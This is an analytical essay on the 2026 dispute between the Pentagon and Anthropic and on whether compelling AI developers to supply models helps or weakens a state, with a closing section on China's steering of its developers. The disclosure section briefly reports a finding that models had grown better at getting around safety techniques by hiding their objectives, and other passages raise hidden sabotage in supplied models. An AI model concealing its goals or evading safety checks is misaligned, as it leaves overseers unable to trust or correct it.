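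But hiring the right individuals is not always enough to build a leading developer. Meta recruited top researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, yet when jhallard wrote in early 2026, Meta had still not regained its place among the leading American developers. Anthropic's founders chose to work together, whereas Meta assembled its team by outbidding other employers. If a state drafted researchers from several companies into one project, the team would resemble Meta's more than Anthropic's, and the state would probably pay its members less than Meta did.

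Automation could make the know-how much easier to take. AI already writes most of the code at leading developers and does a growing share of their research. An AI system that runs experiments usually leaves written records, and its skill is in its weights, so a state could order the developer to hand over both as files. A copied model that does research would also be worth more than one that only answers questions, because with enough computing power it could help build its successor.

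Automation could also make a copied model lose its value sooner. A developer with a better coding model can build the next model faster, so a government with an older copy would fall behind more quickly. Staff at xAI reportedly used Claude for programming until Anthropic cut off their access, which suggests that even a competitor with its own frontier model preferred to use a better one.

According to jhallard, how easily a government can coerce a developer depends mainly on how many people remain indispensable. A developer that relies on 200 researchers is hard to coerce because any of them can leave. If it relied on 15 executives in charge of automated research, it would look more like an ordinary defense contractor, which governments have long experience managing. A patient government might therefore get more by waiting until automation has replaced most of the researchers. But the last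 50 researchers could be the hardest to replace, and officials who believe that the next few months will decide the race are unlikely to wait.

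## Whether one developer can replace another

A government has little reason to force a frontier AI developer to supply a model if a competitor is willing to sell it an equivalent one. This objection to compulsion holds only if the competitor's model is as good at the particular task the first developer refused, the competitor accepts the government's terms, and the model is available at about the same time.

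### The most that compulsion can gain

Suppose a developer refuses today, and its best willing competitor will have an equally good model after a period L, the refusing developer's frontier lead. A government that waits goes without for L. A government that compels the developer still has to wait for any litigation to end (C) and for engineers to install the model on its networks (I). Compulsion therefore brings the model forward by at most:

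L − C − I

If the result is zero or less, waiting would have been at least as quick.

Events in 2026 give rough figures for the lead (L) and the delay from litigation (C). OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 only 17 days after Anthropic released Fable 5, so if those models are about equally good, L is 17 days. jhallard estimated that American developers led Chinese ones by seven months, or 212 days. That is a generous upper limit for L, since a willing American competitor is presumably closer. The two courts that reviewed Anthropic's exclusion ruled 181 and 210 days after the Pentagon's ultimatum expired. However, a company normally has to obey a Defense Production Act order while contesting it, so C could be zero unless a judge suspends the order. The 30 days for installation in the table is an assumption.

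| Frontier lead (L) | Gain if the order takes effect at once | Gain if it waits 181 days for a trial court | Gain if it waits 210 days for an appeals court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 days | None | None | None |
| 90 days | 60 days | None | None |
| 212 days | 182 days | 1 day | None |

Whether a judge suspends the order therefore matters about as much as the size of the lead.

The table understates the benefit of compulsion in two situations. The first is when the government can demand every new release. It would then face the legal delay only once, and afterward would have better models than it could buy elsewhere for as long as the developer kept its lead. The second is when the willing competitor's models are not yet on the government's networks, since the formula assumes they are. In February 2026 Claude was on the Pentagon's classified networks and its main competitors were not, so forcing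 Anthropic to keep supplying Claude would also have spared the Pentagon a slow replacement.

But the Pentagon did not need the DPA for that, because Amodei had offered to help with a handover. An order would have given the Pentagon only the two additional uses Anthropic had ruled out, and that benefit would have lasted only until another developer's model could serve those uses equally well.

### Essential, dangerous or replaceable

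On February 24, Hegseth expressed views of Anthropic that are hard to reconcile. He threatened to compel supply, which implied that the company was essential, and to designate it a supply chain risk, which implied that it was dangerous. He also told its executives that the Pentagon had many other vendors, which implied that Anthropic was replaceable.

A supplier can be both essential and dangerous, as when a country depends on gas from a neighbor it distrusts. Calling a supplier both essential and replaceable is contradictory only if both words refer to the same time. On the most charitable reading, Anthropic was useful at the time, might become unreliable later, and could be replaced within months. This fits what officials said during the dispute. American Security Project's *Is the Pentagon Overstepping with its Threats to Anthropic?* quotes one official as saying of Anthropic that "we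 need them and we need them now". Michael later said that relying on a single model had been a mistake whether or not there was a dispute.

That reading supports a phase-out, a search for other suppliers and perhaps a temporary order to keep the service running. The six-month transition and the Pentagon's agreements with other companies are consistent with it. But Hegseth threatened to use the DPA to get Claude without restrictions, not as a temporary bridge. Michael was also still negotiating a new contract with Anthropic the day after Hegseth signed the designation. A simpler reading is that both threats were bargaining, and officials picked whichever description of Anthropic put more pressure on the company.

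### Which developers signed, and on what terms

Anthropic had never been the Pentagon's only AI supplier. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements at the same time as Anthropic in July 2025. But only Anthropic had a model in use on classified networks. A few days before the ultimatum ran out, xAI agreed to put Grok on those networks, but sources told Axios that Grok was unlikely to be a like-for-like replacement for Claude (*Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*, 2026). Gemini and ChatGPT were then available only on unclassified systems.

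OpenAI announced its own classified agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. On May 1, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* listed eight companies: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Their products may run at Impact Level 6, which covers secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. The agreements allow "lawful operational use".

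The Pentagon has less choice than a list of eight companies suggests. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly provide cloud computing, and Reflection is a startup that had not publicly released a model by July. That leaves OpenAI, Google and xAI as the realistic substitutes for Anthropic, which fits Stanley's sworn statement that four proprietary models were suitable. The announcement was also partly a statement of intent. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that some companies were still finalizing their contracts, and that the Pentagon had not said when the models would be available or what it was paying.

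It is also unclear whether the other developers accepted what Anthropic refused. OpenAI said its agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. If those limits are real, the Pentagon accepted roughly the same terms from OpenAI that it had rejected from Anthropic, and it cannot turn to OpenAI for the uses Anthropic refused. Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, points out that OpenAI can enforce the limits only by ending the contract. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, though OpenAI was a rival that had just taken Anthropic's customer.

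The contracts would settle the question, but they are secret. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight contracts and asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies narrower language than it offered Anthropic. According to Warren, the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing about the terms except that they allow all lawful operational use.

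A willing supplier may also have to change its model. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI, citing documents that The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The government would find it very hard to obtain such changes by court order, which is probably the best argument for buying from a willing developer even if its model is slightly worse.

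### How long the replacement took

The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products fell on September 1. Some offices moved quickly. A colonel said on March 20 that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). But in early June the Pentagon was still testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). ChatGPT and Grok did not join Gemini on the unclassified platform GenAI.mil until August 31, the day before the deadline (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

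On September 10, nine days after the deadline, Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models. He told Vincent and other reporters that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October, the BBC learned that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (BBC News Mundo, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). In a South Korean account of the BBC story, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, 정 (2026) attributes a delay of about two months to the number of systems that contained Claude, but the dates suggest a delay of at most five weeks.

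Replacing Claude took up to seven months, though the most important system was finished well before the rest. Most of that time went to testing the new models and replacing Claude in contractors' software. A senior defense official had predicted in February that it would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle" Anthropic's tools.

These seven months are much longer than any likely gap in ability between the leading American developers. For a military that depends on one supplier, the systems already using that supplier's model are a bigger obstacle to switching than the supplier's technical lead. The Pentagon can remove this obstacle in advance by keeping several models on its networks, as it now does. The next time a developer refuses, switching should be faster and the case for compulsion weaker.

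A sudden cutoff would have been much worse than this planned exit, because Claude stayed available until its replacements were ready.

### What users reported

Michael said the transition had "been great" and that people using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than either. He had led the dispute with Anthropic, so he had a strong reason to praise its replacements. The comparison was also probably unfair to Anthropic, because the Pentagon began removing Claude in March and had little reason to install newer versions of it. But his account still fits the objection, which predicts that users will stop missing an older model.

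Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil could not connect to other software, build agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) or work inside an email inbox, but did not blame the government's models. Forcing Anthropic to supply a better model would not have fixed these limitations.

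### How far apart the leading models are

The leading American models seem close in general ability. Michael said the Pentagon wanted several suppliers because the leader changes every month, or maybe every week. Grok's progress is consistent with this, since insiders doubted in February that it could replace Claude, and the Pentagon was relying on it in combat soon afterward. Even Chinese systems were close behind on the general measure Abiri cites. But models with similar average scores can still differ greatly on a particular task, and those scores are weak evidence of how well a model does classified work.

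Cyber operations are the most likely exception. At a Senate hearing in June, Senator Mark Warner, citing the general who heads the NSA, said that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. This does not show how far ahead Anthropic is, because Warner did not say how other developers' models would have done on the same systems.

Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". They were asking the government to lift its export controls on Anthropic, a request that is easier to justify if other models are just as capable. But many of them said they regularly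 used other companies' models and open-source ones for security audits, so they had practical experience to draw on. Anthropic's own tests also support their view, since weaker models found the flaws described in Amazon's report on Fable 5.

### The government's continued interest in Mythos

Federal agencies acted as if the choice of leading model mattered. Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7, five weeks after the designation, and gave government partners access. On April 17, Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports from around that time that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model and that the NSA and NASA were starting to deploy it.

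*Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that by June other agencies also wanted Mythos but had no clear White House guidance on whether they could use it. Later that month, parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's most powerful model even though the Pentagon had declared the company a security risk. The government could reasonably argue that searching for software flaws is different from building a model into a weapons network, where sabotage could kill people, but it never made that argument in court. Judge Lin noted that it submitted no evidence to explain why it wanted to work with a supplier it considered an intolerable risk.

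The agencies' interest suggests that Anthropic had a lead in cyber operations, at least for a few months. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic was offering its help to national security customers for free, and a sensible agency would try a free model even if it was only slightly better. More importantly for the question of compulsion, Anthropic gave the agencies Mythos willingly, and its military terms already allowed offensive cyber operations. The government therefore had no need to compel Anthropic in the field where the company was hardest to replace.

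### When a short lead could still justify force

The formula sets an upper limit on the time compulsion can gain, but it doesn't measure how useful that time is. If a model finds flaws in a rival's networks that no other model can find, a state that gets the model 60 days early has 60 days to exploit those flaws. For sorting documents, the same 60 days would hardly matter. A government could therefore reasonably decide that a short lead in cyber operations justifies compulsion and a longer lead in office work does not.

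A lead could also become more valuable if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose one developer is a month ahead of another, and each becomes four times faster at research once it builds a certain model. By the time the second developer builds that model, the first is ahead by four months' worth of research at the old pace. The second is still only one month behind on the calendar, but the gap in ability is much larger than before.

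This makes compulsion more tempting but not necessarily more effective, because faster research raises both the value of a lead and the harm done by delay. If the courts took six months, the willing developer would still have passed the disputed model five months before the government received it. The objection would fail only if the willing developer could not speed up at all, perhaps because it lacked chips, so that the other developer pulled further ahead every month.

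### If every developer refused

The objection also fails if all the leading developers refuse the same use. This seemed possible for a day or two in February. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would share Anthropic's limits in its own negotiations, and Jeff Dean, who leads AI work at Google, raised similar concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a public letter supporting Anthropic, and more than 100 at Google asked their company to adopt the same limits, according to American Security Project.

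OpenAI then signed its agreement, and Google signed one by May. A joint refusal is hard to sustain because each company can win the others' business by giving in first. American antitrust law also restricts agreements among competitors to refuse a customer. Refusal is more likely to hold if employees at every company object to a particular use so strongly that they won't build it, but then an order to any one company would meet the same resistance.

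### Compulsion as an example to others

Even if a government could replace a developer, it might still compel that developer to show others that refusing is useless, so that they comply without being ordered to. Officials seem to have thought this way about Anthropic. Lin found that the measures against it reflected a desire to make "a public example" of the company. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the May agreements with other developers would push Anthropic to give way.

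If the government wants to set an example, excluding a developer is a more natural choice than compelling it. The easier a developer is to replace, the weaker the case for forcing it to supply a model, and the less the government loses by shutting it out. Anthropic did not give in, and it is hard to tell whether its exclusion influenced other developers. xAI had agreed to classified use before the exclusion, and the Pentagon was already negotiating with Google and OpenAI, so all three might have signed anyway.

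### Open-weight models as a fallback

The government can also use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Nobody can withdraw a copy once the government has it, and government engineers can retrain the model to remove refusals. This would give the government much of what it would gain by seizing a developer's weights, without a court case. When Michael announced the May agreements, which include NVIDIA and Reflection, he described working with open-source suppliers as a new effort.

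The main drawback is that the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the American leaders. Duffy argues that recent Chinese models offer many of the same capabilities as Claude or ChatGPT at a fraction of the price. To show how widely they are used, Duffy notes that Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for over 40 percent of new models that people build by adapting existing ones. That popularity isn't evidence of quality, since many developers simply want a cheap model they can modify. The Pentagon also excluded Anthropic because nobody can fully inspect a "black box", so running a Chinese model on secret networks would be awkward. Testing and retraining could reduce the risk of hidden behavior but not eliminate it.

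If every American developer refuses, a fallback of this kind still limits what the government can gain from compulsion. What matters then is the lead over the best open-weight model. If that lead is about seven months, the last row of the table applies, and the government gains up to 182 days if the order takes effect at once and almost nothing if it waits for a court. This limit depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best weights until an American company such as Reflection can match them.

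## Whether coercion weakens the state that uses it

A state can win its dispute with a developer and still end up weaker if the pressure damages the industry the state depends on. People who make this objection to coercion predict some or all of these effects: key staff will leave or work more slowly, investors and customers will avoid a company that the government has attacked, other firms will stay out of defense work, developers will stop reporting dangerous capabilities, and foreign buyers will look for other suppliers.

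The events of 2026 are only a partial test of these predictions, because much of the coercion was brief. On March 26, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended most of the measures against Anthropic, 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced them. One of the two supply chain risk designations stayed in force. The June controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days. No developer had to supply or retrain a model under a legal order. If the damage was small, the reason could be that coercion does little harm or that the courts and the Commerce Department ended most of it early.

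### Staff

A government can give orders to a company, but it can't make a particular researcher stay or work hard. jhallard thinks this gives the best researchers unusual leverage. They can move to a rival at will because California has no non-compete agreements. A surprising number already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so higher pay does little to keep them.

Many employees objected to the government's conduct in 2026. Hundreds at Google and OpenAI signed the public letter, and 38 people from major AI companies told the California court that the measures could "chill open deliberation" among those best placed to understand the technology's dangers. But signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. Anthropic also did not obviously slow down. It announced Mythos 39 days after the Pentagon's ultimatum expired and released Fable 5 nine weeks later, although much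 of the work on both had presumably begun before the dispute.

Resignations are more likely at a company that gives in to the government than at Anthropic, which was punished for a position that many of its staff probably share. The punishment could have made them more loyal. Google's history suggests that the risk has shrunk even at companies that give in. After thousands of its employees protested in 2018, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon program that led to the Maven Smart System. In 2026 it signed a classified agreement even though more than 100 employees had asked it to adopt Anthropic's limits.

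Many researchers at frontier developers are foreigners on work visas, and jhallard thinks threatening their right to work might be more damaging than seizing data centers. In June, Commerce's order briefly barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's best models, but it did not threaten their jobs or right to stay in the country.

### Investors and customers

Investors should pay less for a company if the government might take its technology or ban its products, and customers have reason to avoid a supplier they could suddenly lose. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports executives' warnings that the government's actions could undermine investors' confidence and make it more expensive to raise money. It also reports that Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, expected an immediate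 loss of more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue.

Anthropic's revenue nevertheless grew to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune described in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). The growth rates in that article imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, when the dispute came to a head, and $11.6 billion in the second. The loss Ramasamy expected works out to about $38 million a quarter, or 0.2 percent of third-quarter revenue.

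Investors also kept buying. On June 2, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, largely because of its early focus on business customers. A week later, Rolfes' *Anthropic* (2026) examined what the company would have to show investors to justify a $965 billion valuation. The June controls and Anthropic's defeat in the appeals court followed. At the end of its first day on the stock market in November, the company was worth about $1.75 trillion.

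Rapid growth can raise a company's valuation even if investors are worried about politics, so the ratio of valuation to revenue is a better test of that worry than valuation alone. In early 2026, jhallard put the valuations of frontier developers at about 25 times revenue. Anthropic's $1.75 trillion valuation was about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. This rough comparison shows no sign of a large discount for political risk.

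Nobody knows how much Anthropic would have earned without the dispute. The company told the court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. Its revenue for the first three quarters was about $33 billion, so it could have lost that much and still grown very fast. Growth slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Lost sales might explain a little of that, though a company of this size could hardly keep doubling every quarter.

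The limited scope of the legal ban also helped keep the outcome mild. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers on March 5 that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them. The estimate of several billion dollars assumed all the restrictions would stand. The mild outcome is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a government could cut a developer off from every company that sells to the military.

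Anthropic still considers the dispute a danger to its business. In its prospectus, the document describing the company to investors before its first public sale of shares, it warns of "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company thinks customers might delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. Lawyers put almost every conceivable risk into a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence that any of this will happen.

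Even heavy losses for investors might not have made Anthropic give in. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an independent trust can generally choose a majority of the board, and a company controlled by the founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Ordinary shareholders can sell their shares but cannot easily replace the people who refused the Pentagon's terms.

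### Other suppliers

For more than 30 years, Congress has told agencies to buy commercial technology wherever they can, to avoid the cost and delay of developing their own. This policy depends on companies wanting the business. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four trade associations warned that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government work is worth the risk.

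Companies might avoid selling to the military because they could lose more revenue from a designation than they gain from a contract. Suppose a contract brings in $100 million a year, the most that Anthropic's agreement could have averaged, and a designation would cost the company $3 billion in sales. If the chance of a designation is above about 3.3 percent a year, the company can expect to lose more revenue than the contract brings in. It could avoid most of that risk by never selling to the military.

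The burden also fell on contractors that had accepted all the Pentagon's terms. The trade associations explained that companies use Claude to write code, test security and find vulnerabilities, and often cannot tell which parts of a product it helped to make. To comply, a contractor has to check whether Claude is used in any of its work for the Pentagon. The government also disrupted its own work. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's models.

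So far, however, the largest developers have not withdrawn from defense work. OpenAI signed with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and Google did so within about two months. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) documents close military ties at OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic itself, using contract records that Biddle obtained through a lawsuit. Anthropic never rejected defense work in general. It said in its response to Hegseth's announcement that it had supported American forces since June 2024 and had "every intention of continuing to do so".

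It is hard to tell why a developer signs an agreement with the Pentagon. It may want the revenue or believe in the work, but it may also need officials' goodwill to release its models. If it signs to keep that goodwill, its signature shows that pressure works, at least for now. Coercion may also drive away developers with reservations or keep them quiet. The Pentagon would then have suppliers that agree to everything and are less likely to warn it that a model is not ready for a particular use.

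Smaller companies have more reason to leave, because a designation could bankrupt them and the government has less need to settle a dispute with them. CCIA, one of the associations behind the brief, argues that the September appeals ruling worsens their position by turning a law against foreign espionage into a potential way to coerce vendors. The associations represent companies that want to keep selling on their own terms, so they had a strong reason to emphasize the danger. Their prediction may take years to test, because companies rarely announce a decision not to bid.

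### Disclosure of dangerous capabilities

A developer usually learns what its model can do before anyone else. If reporting a dangerous ability leads to an order to withdraw the model, the developer has a reason to report less, or to skip the test that would reveal it. This could hurt the state more than a lost contract would, because officials can't prepare for a danger they don't know about.

The longer controls last, the stronger a developer's incentive to hide a capability that might trigger them. In the second quarter, Anthropic earned an average of about $127 million a day. If withdrawing its newest models cost it a tenth of its sales, an 18-day withdrawal would cost about $230 million and a 180-day withdrawal about $2.3 billion. If reporting a capability made a withdrawal order 10 percentage points more likely, the expected cost of reporting it would be $23 million for the shorter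 withdrawal and $230 million for the longer one. A large developer might accept an expected loss of $23 million to keep good relations with the government, but $230 million would tempt many companies to stay silent.

Anthropic disclosed a great deal in 2026 despite the government's treatment of it. Only weeks after the government called it a security risk, the company briefed senior officials at several agencies about Mythos before giving anyone outside the company access. After the June controls, it promised officials earlier access to its models and threat reports. Its October prospectus included about 94 pages on risks. According to Nolan, these included the finding that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives.

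Some of this evidence is weak. Securities law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, and Anthropic made its June promises under pressure. Anthropic also warns the public about dangers more readily than most companies, so others might react differently. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) includes an analyst's warning that the June action could discourage developers from releasing models.

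The June case also suggests that staying silent may not protect a developer, because Amazon's researchers, not Anthropic's, produced the report behind the order. But if outside reports lead to sudden bans, developers may let fewer outsiders test their models. Clear rules on what triggers a control and how long it can last would weaken the incentives to stay silent and to limit outside testing.

### Allies and foreign buyers

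The June order gave foreign customers good reason to worry that Washington might cut off the American models on which they build important services. A hospital in Canada or a ministry in Japan would have lost the models despite having done nothing to cause the dispute. Roytburg's article included the view that foreign customers could turn to models from their own countries, and the trade associations warned that the Pentagon's measures would help China export its AI.

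European suppliers might also benefit. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, argues that the fight "could not take this shape" in Europe. But a European government that distrusts both American and Chinese suppliers would have to accept a weaker model. This limits how many buyers can leave in the short term but also gives their governments a reason to pay for alternatives.

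Anthropic restored access on July 1, and its revenue was 47 percent higher in the third quarter than in the second. If foreign customers left in large numbers, American sales must have more than made up for it. But businesses often sign contracts for a year or more, and governments take longer still to change suppliers, so three months is too short to judge the effect on trust. Allied governments could also keep buying American models while quietly preparing to replace them.

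### The downward spiral

jhallard's imagined story of a government that makes ever larger demands combines several of these claims, because each loss causes the next. After the forced retraining, the staff don't strike, but they work fewer late nights, communicate more formally and write memos to protect themselves. Three or four essential people then leave within a month, probably starting with researchers who work on making models safe. Their managers have to reorganize several teams, which slows the whole company.

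Frontier developers sign large contracts for computing power because they expect to keep growing and raising funds. If political risk lowers a developer's value, it can raise less money, and those contracts begin to look risky. The government cannot let the company fail, because cloud companies and investors would suffer too, so it guarantees the debts and demands seats on the board. Security clearances then divide the staff into those who have them and those who don't, development slows further, and customers leave. With fewer customers, the company has less money and less feedback for training its next model.

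| Step in the spiral | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The government forces a developer to supply a model on its terms | The Pentagon threatened this, then excluded Anthropic instead |
| Staff slow down, and forced retraining takes twice as long as usual | Untested, because nobody forced a retraining |
| Key researchers leave and teams reorganize | Employees protested through letters and a court brief, but no forced retraining tested whether they would leave |
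| Political risk lowers the developer's value and makes funding scarce | Anthropic's value rose, and it raised about $81 billion in its share sale |
| The government guarantees the developer's debts and joins its board | Did not happen |
| Customers leave | More than 100 asked worried questions and one partner switched models for a federal contract, but revenue grew |
| The developer falls behind | Anthropic's models were still among the strongest in December |

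Events in 2026 tested the financial step of the argument best, and its prediction failed. That does not refute the whole argument, because jhallard was describing a company that loses in court and remains under government pressure, whereas Anthropic won an early injunction. Anthropic also has more to lose now if investors change their minds, because by November it had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, or 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

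jhallard expects many of the story's details to be wrong. The steps also depend on one another, so the spiral could stop at any of them. If business customers keep buying, for example, the developer will not need a bailout.

Officials can easily measure test scores, paperwork and willingness to sign, but they can't easily tell which company will have the best model in six months. If they reward what they can measure, developers will put more effort into looking cooperative and less into research. This argument from jhallard's essay may prove more accurate than its more dramatic claims. jhallard also points out that Washington restricts chip exports to protect a lead of several months over China, and could lose some of that lead by disrupting its own developers.

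### Dependence as a security risk

The government replies that depending on a supplier that can withhold or alter its next model is also risky. In court, it justified Anthropic's risk designation by citing the opacity and speed of AI development and a breakdown of trust, according to MLex's *US says model opacity, trust breakdown behind Anthropic risk designation*. On this view, ending the dependence justifies some lost sales and angry researchers.

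Officials are right that the Pentagon had become too dependent on Claude. By October it had several suppliers for its classified networks, so in that respect the state came out of the dispute stronger.

But the Pentagon could have added those suppliers without calling Anthropic a security risk. Hidden changes are also a danger with any developer, since even one that accepts every contract term could deliver a flawed or altered model.

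The reply is also a better argument for excluding a developer than for compelling it. If officials fear that a developer will sabotage its model, forcing it to build a new version gives it a stronger motive and another opportunity to do so. A government that believes its own warning would be foolish to order a new model from that developer, and should stop using the existing ones as soon as it safely can.

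There is little evidence of how much danger the Pentagon avoided. When the California court issued its final ruling in August, its injunction had been in force for five months, and the government had not shown that permanently cancelling the measures would harm national security. But the other designation was still protecting Pentagon systems during that time, so the absence of harm is weaker evidence that the danger was small. According to the trade associations' brief, Michael had told the appeals court only that the Pentagon was still working with counterintelligence and law enforcement to assess whether Anthropic's models might contain technical exploits.

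### Less forceful alternatives

A negotiated contract could have met several of the Pentagon's needs. It could have guaranteed that the military keeps a tested version for a fixed period, and required the supplier to give months of notice before leaving and to help with the handover. It could also have defined exceptions in advance, so that no commander would have to call a company during an operation. Negotiation fails when neither side will give up a principle, as happened in February. The relationship still survived, and in April Trump said that a deal for military use was "possible", according to a CNBC headline cited by TechNet.

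Buying from several developers, as the Pentagon now does, protects the military against losing one of them. If each of three suppliers had an independent 10 percent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, the probability of losing all three would be 0.1 percent. In practice the chances are not independent, because developers rely on many of the same chips and cloud companies and might object to the same uses. The Pentagon also has to pay to test and maintain every model, including those it rarely uses.

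To become less dependent on developers, the government needs enough skilled staff to test new model versions, run them on its own networks and adapt open-weight models for uses that companies refuse. It does not need to build a frontier model in-house, which would cost far more. Good testers would also give it some protection against hidden changes by any supplier, which a contract clause or a designation cannot provide. The main obstacle is pay, since they can earn much more at a developer.

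Legislation could resolve some of the disagreement. If Congress set clear limits on AI surveillance of Americans, a clause allowing "any lawful use" would permit less, and a developer might accept it without giving up its position. For autonomous weapons, a law could set a reliability standard that systems must meet before the military uses them. Even with such laws, a developer might still be unwilling to supply the military.

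None of these measures would help if the military urgently needed a model that only one unwilling developer could provide. In that case, a temporary order to keep an existing service running would do less damage than forced retraining or seizure. The developer's engineers would not have to build anything they object to, the company would keep its weights, and officials could use the time to find a replacement.

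## China's direction of its developers and the reactions of rivals

The Chinese government can put more pressure on a company than the US government can, but it has mostly left its leading AI developers in private hands. The Cairo Review calls this arrangement "state steering". Officials shape what a company does through permits, chips, contracts and party contacts, so they have little need to take it over. Americans who want to compel AI developers usually have China in mind, and many in Washington assume that Beijing could nationalize its leading developers overnight.

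Some of these methods leave few public traces, so outsiders can seldom prove that they led to a particular decision. The Communist Party has organizations inside many private companies, and officials can use them to tell executives what the government expects. State-owned companies are also important customers, so a developer that ignores official guidance may lose business.

The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has more formal powers. It licenses AI services for the domestic market, polices transfers of data abroad and can order a product withdrawn without going to court, according to Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*. In September 2026 it summoned seven Chinese developers that Anthropic had just accused of distillation, saying they had passed their customers' requests to Claude and collected its answers. The Information reported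 in *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* that the regulator was investigating two of the seven over sensitive user data that may have reached Anthropic. Officials had questioned staff at both but had not decided on a penalty.

### Control over chips

Beijing has most clearly affected developers' work by influencing which chips they use. After DeepSeek's R1 model became famous in early 2025, officials encouraged the company to use Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek had persistent technical problems training its next model on them. It had to delay the release and return to Nvidia's chips for training, though it kept Huawei's for running the finished model, according to a Financial Times report relayed by insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025).

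In 2026 China's government rationed Nvidia's H200, an older but still useful chip that Trump had cleared for export to China. The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent* reported that officials had told companies to buy foreign chips only when necessary, and had discussed requiring companies to buy a set proportion of Chinese chips alongside their H200s. By July the government planned to admit fewer than 200,000 H200s, less than half the number companies had requested. Developers could use them only for training, and not on sensitive data such as customer information (Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026)).

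ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 H200s each that summer, although Washington had cleared some Chinese companies to buy up to 100,000. Beijing told companies to keep most of their chips in Hong Kong, where power and space are scarce, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026). At 700 watts each, 200,000 chips would draw 140 megawatts before cooling, about a quarter of Hong Kong's data center capacity.

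These limits protect Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers at the expense of Chinese AI developers. A state that directs a whole industry has several aims besides getting the best model soonest. As the shortage worsened, officials had to adjust, and in September they signaled that they might let some companies buy another Nvidia chip, according to Liu's *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*.

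### Control over staff and foreign sales

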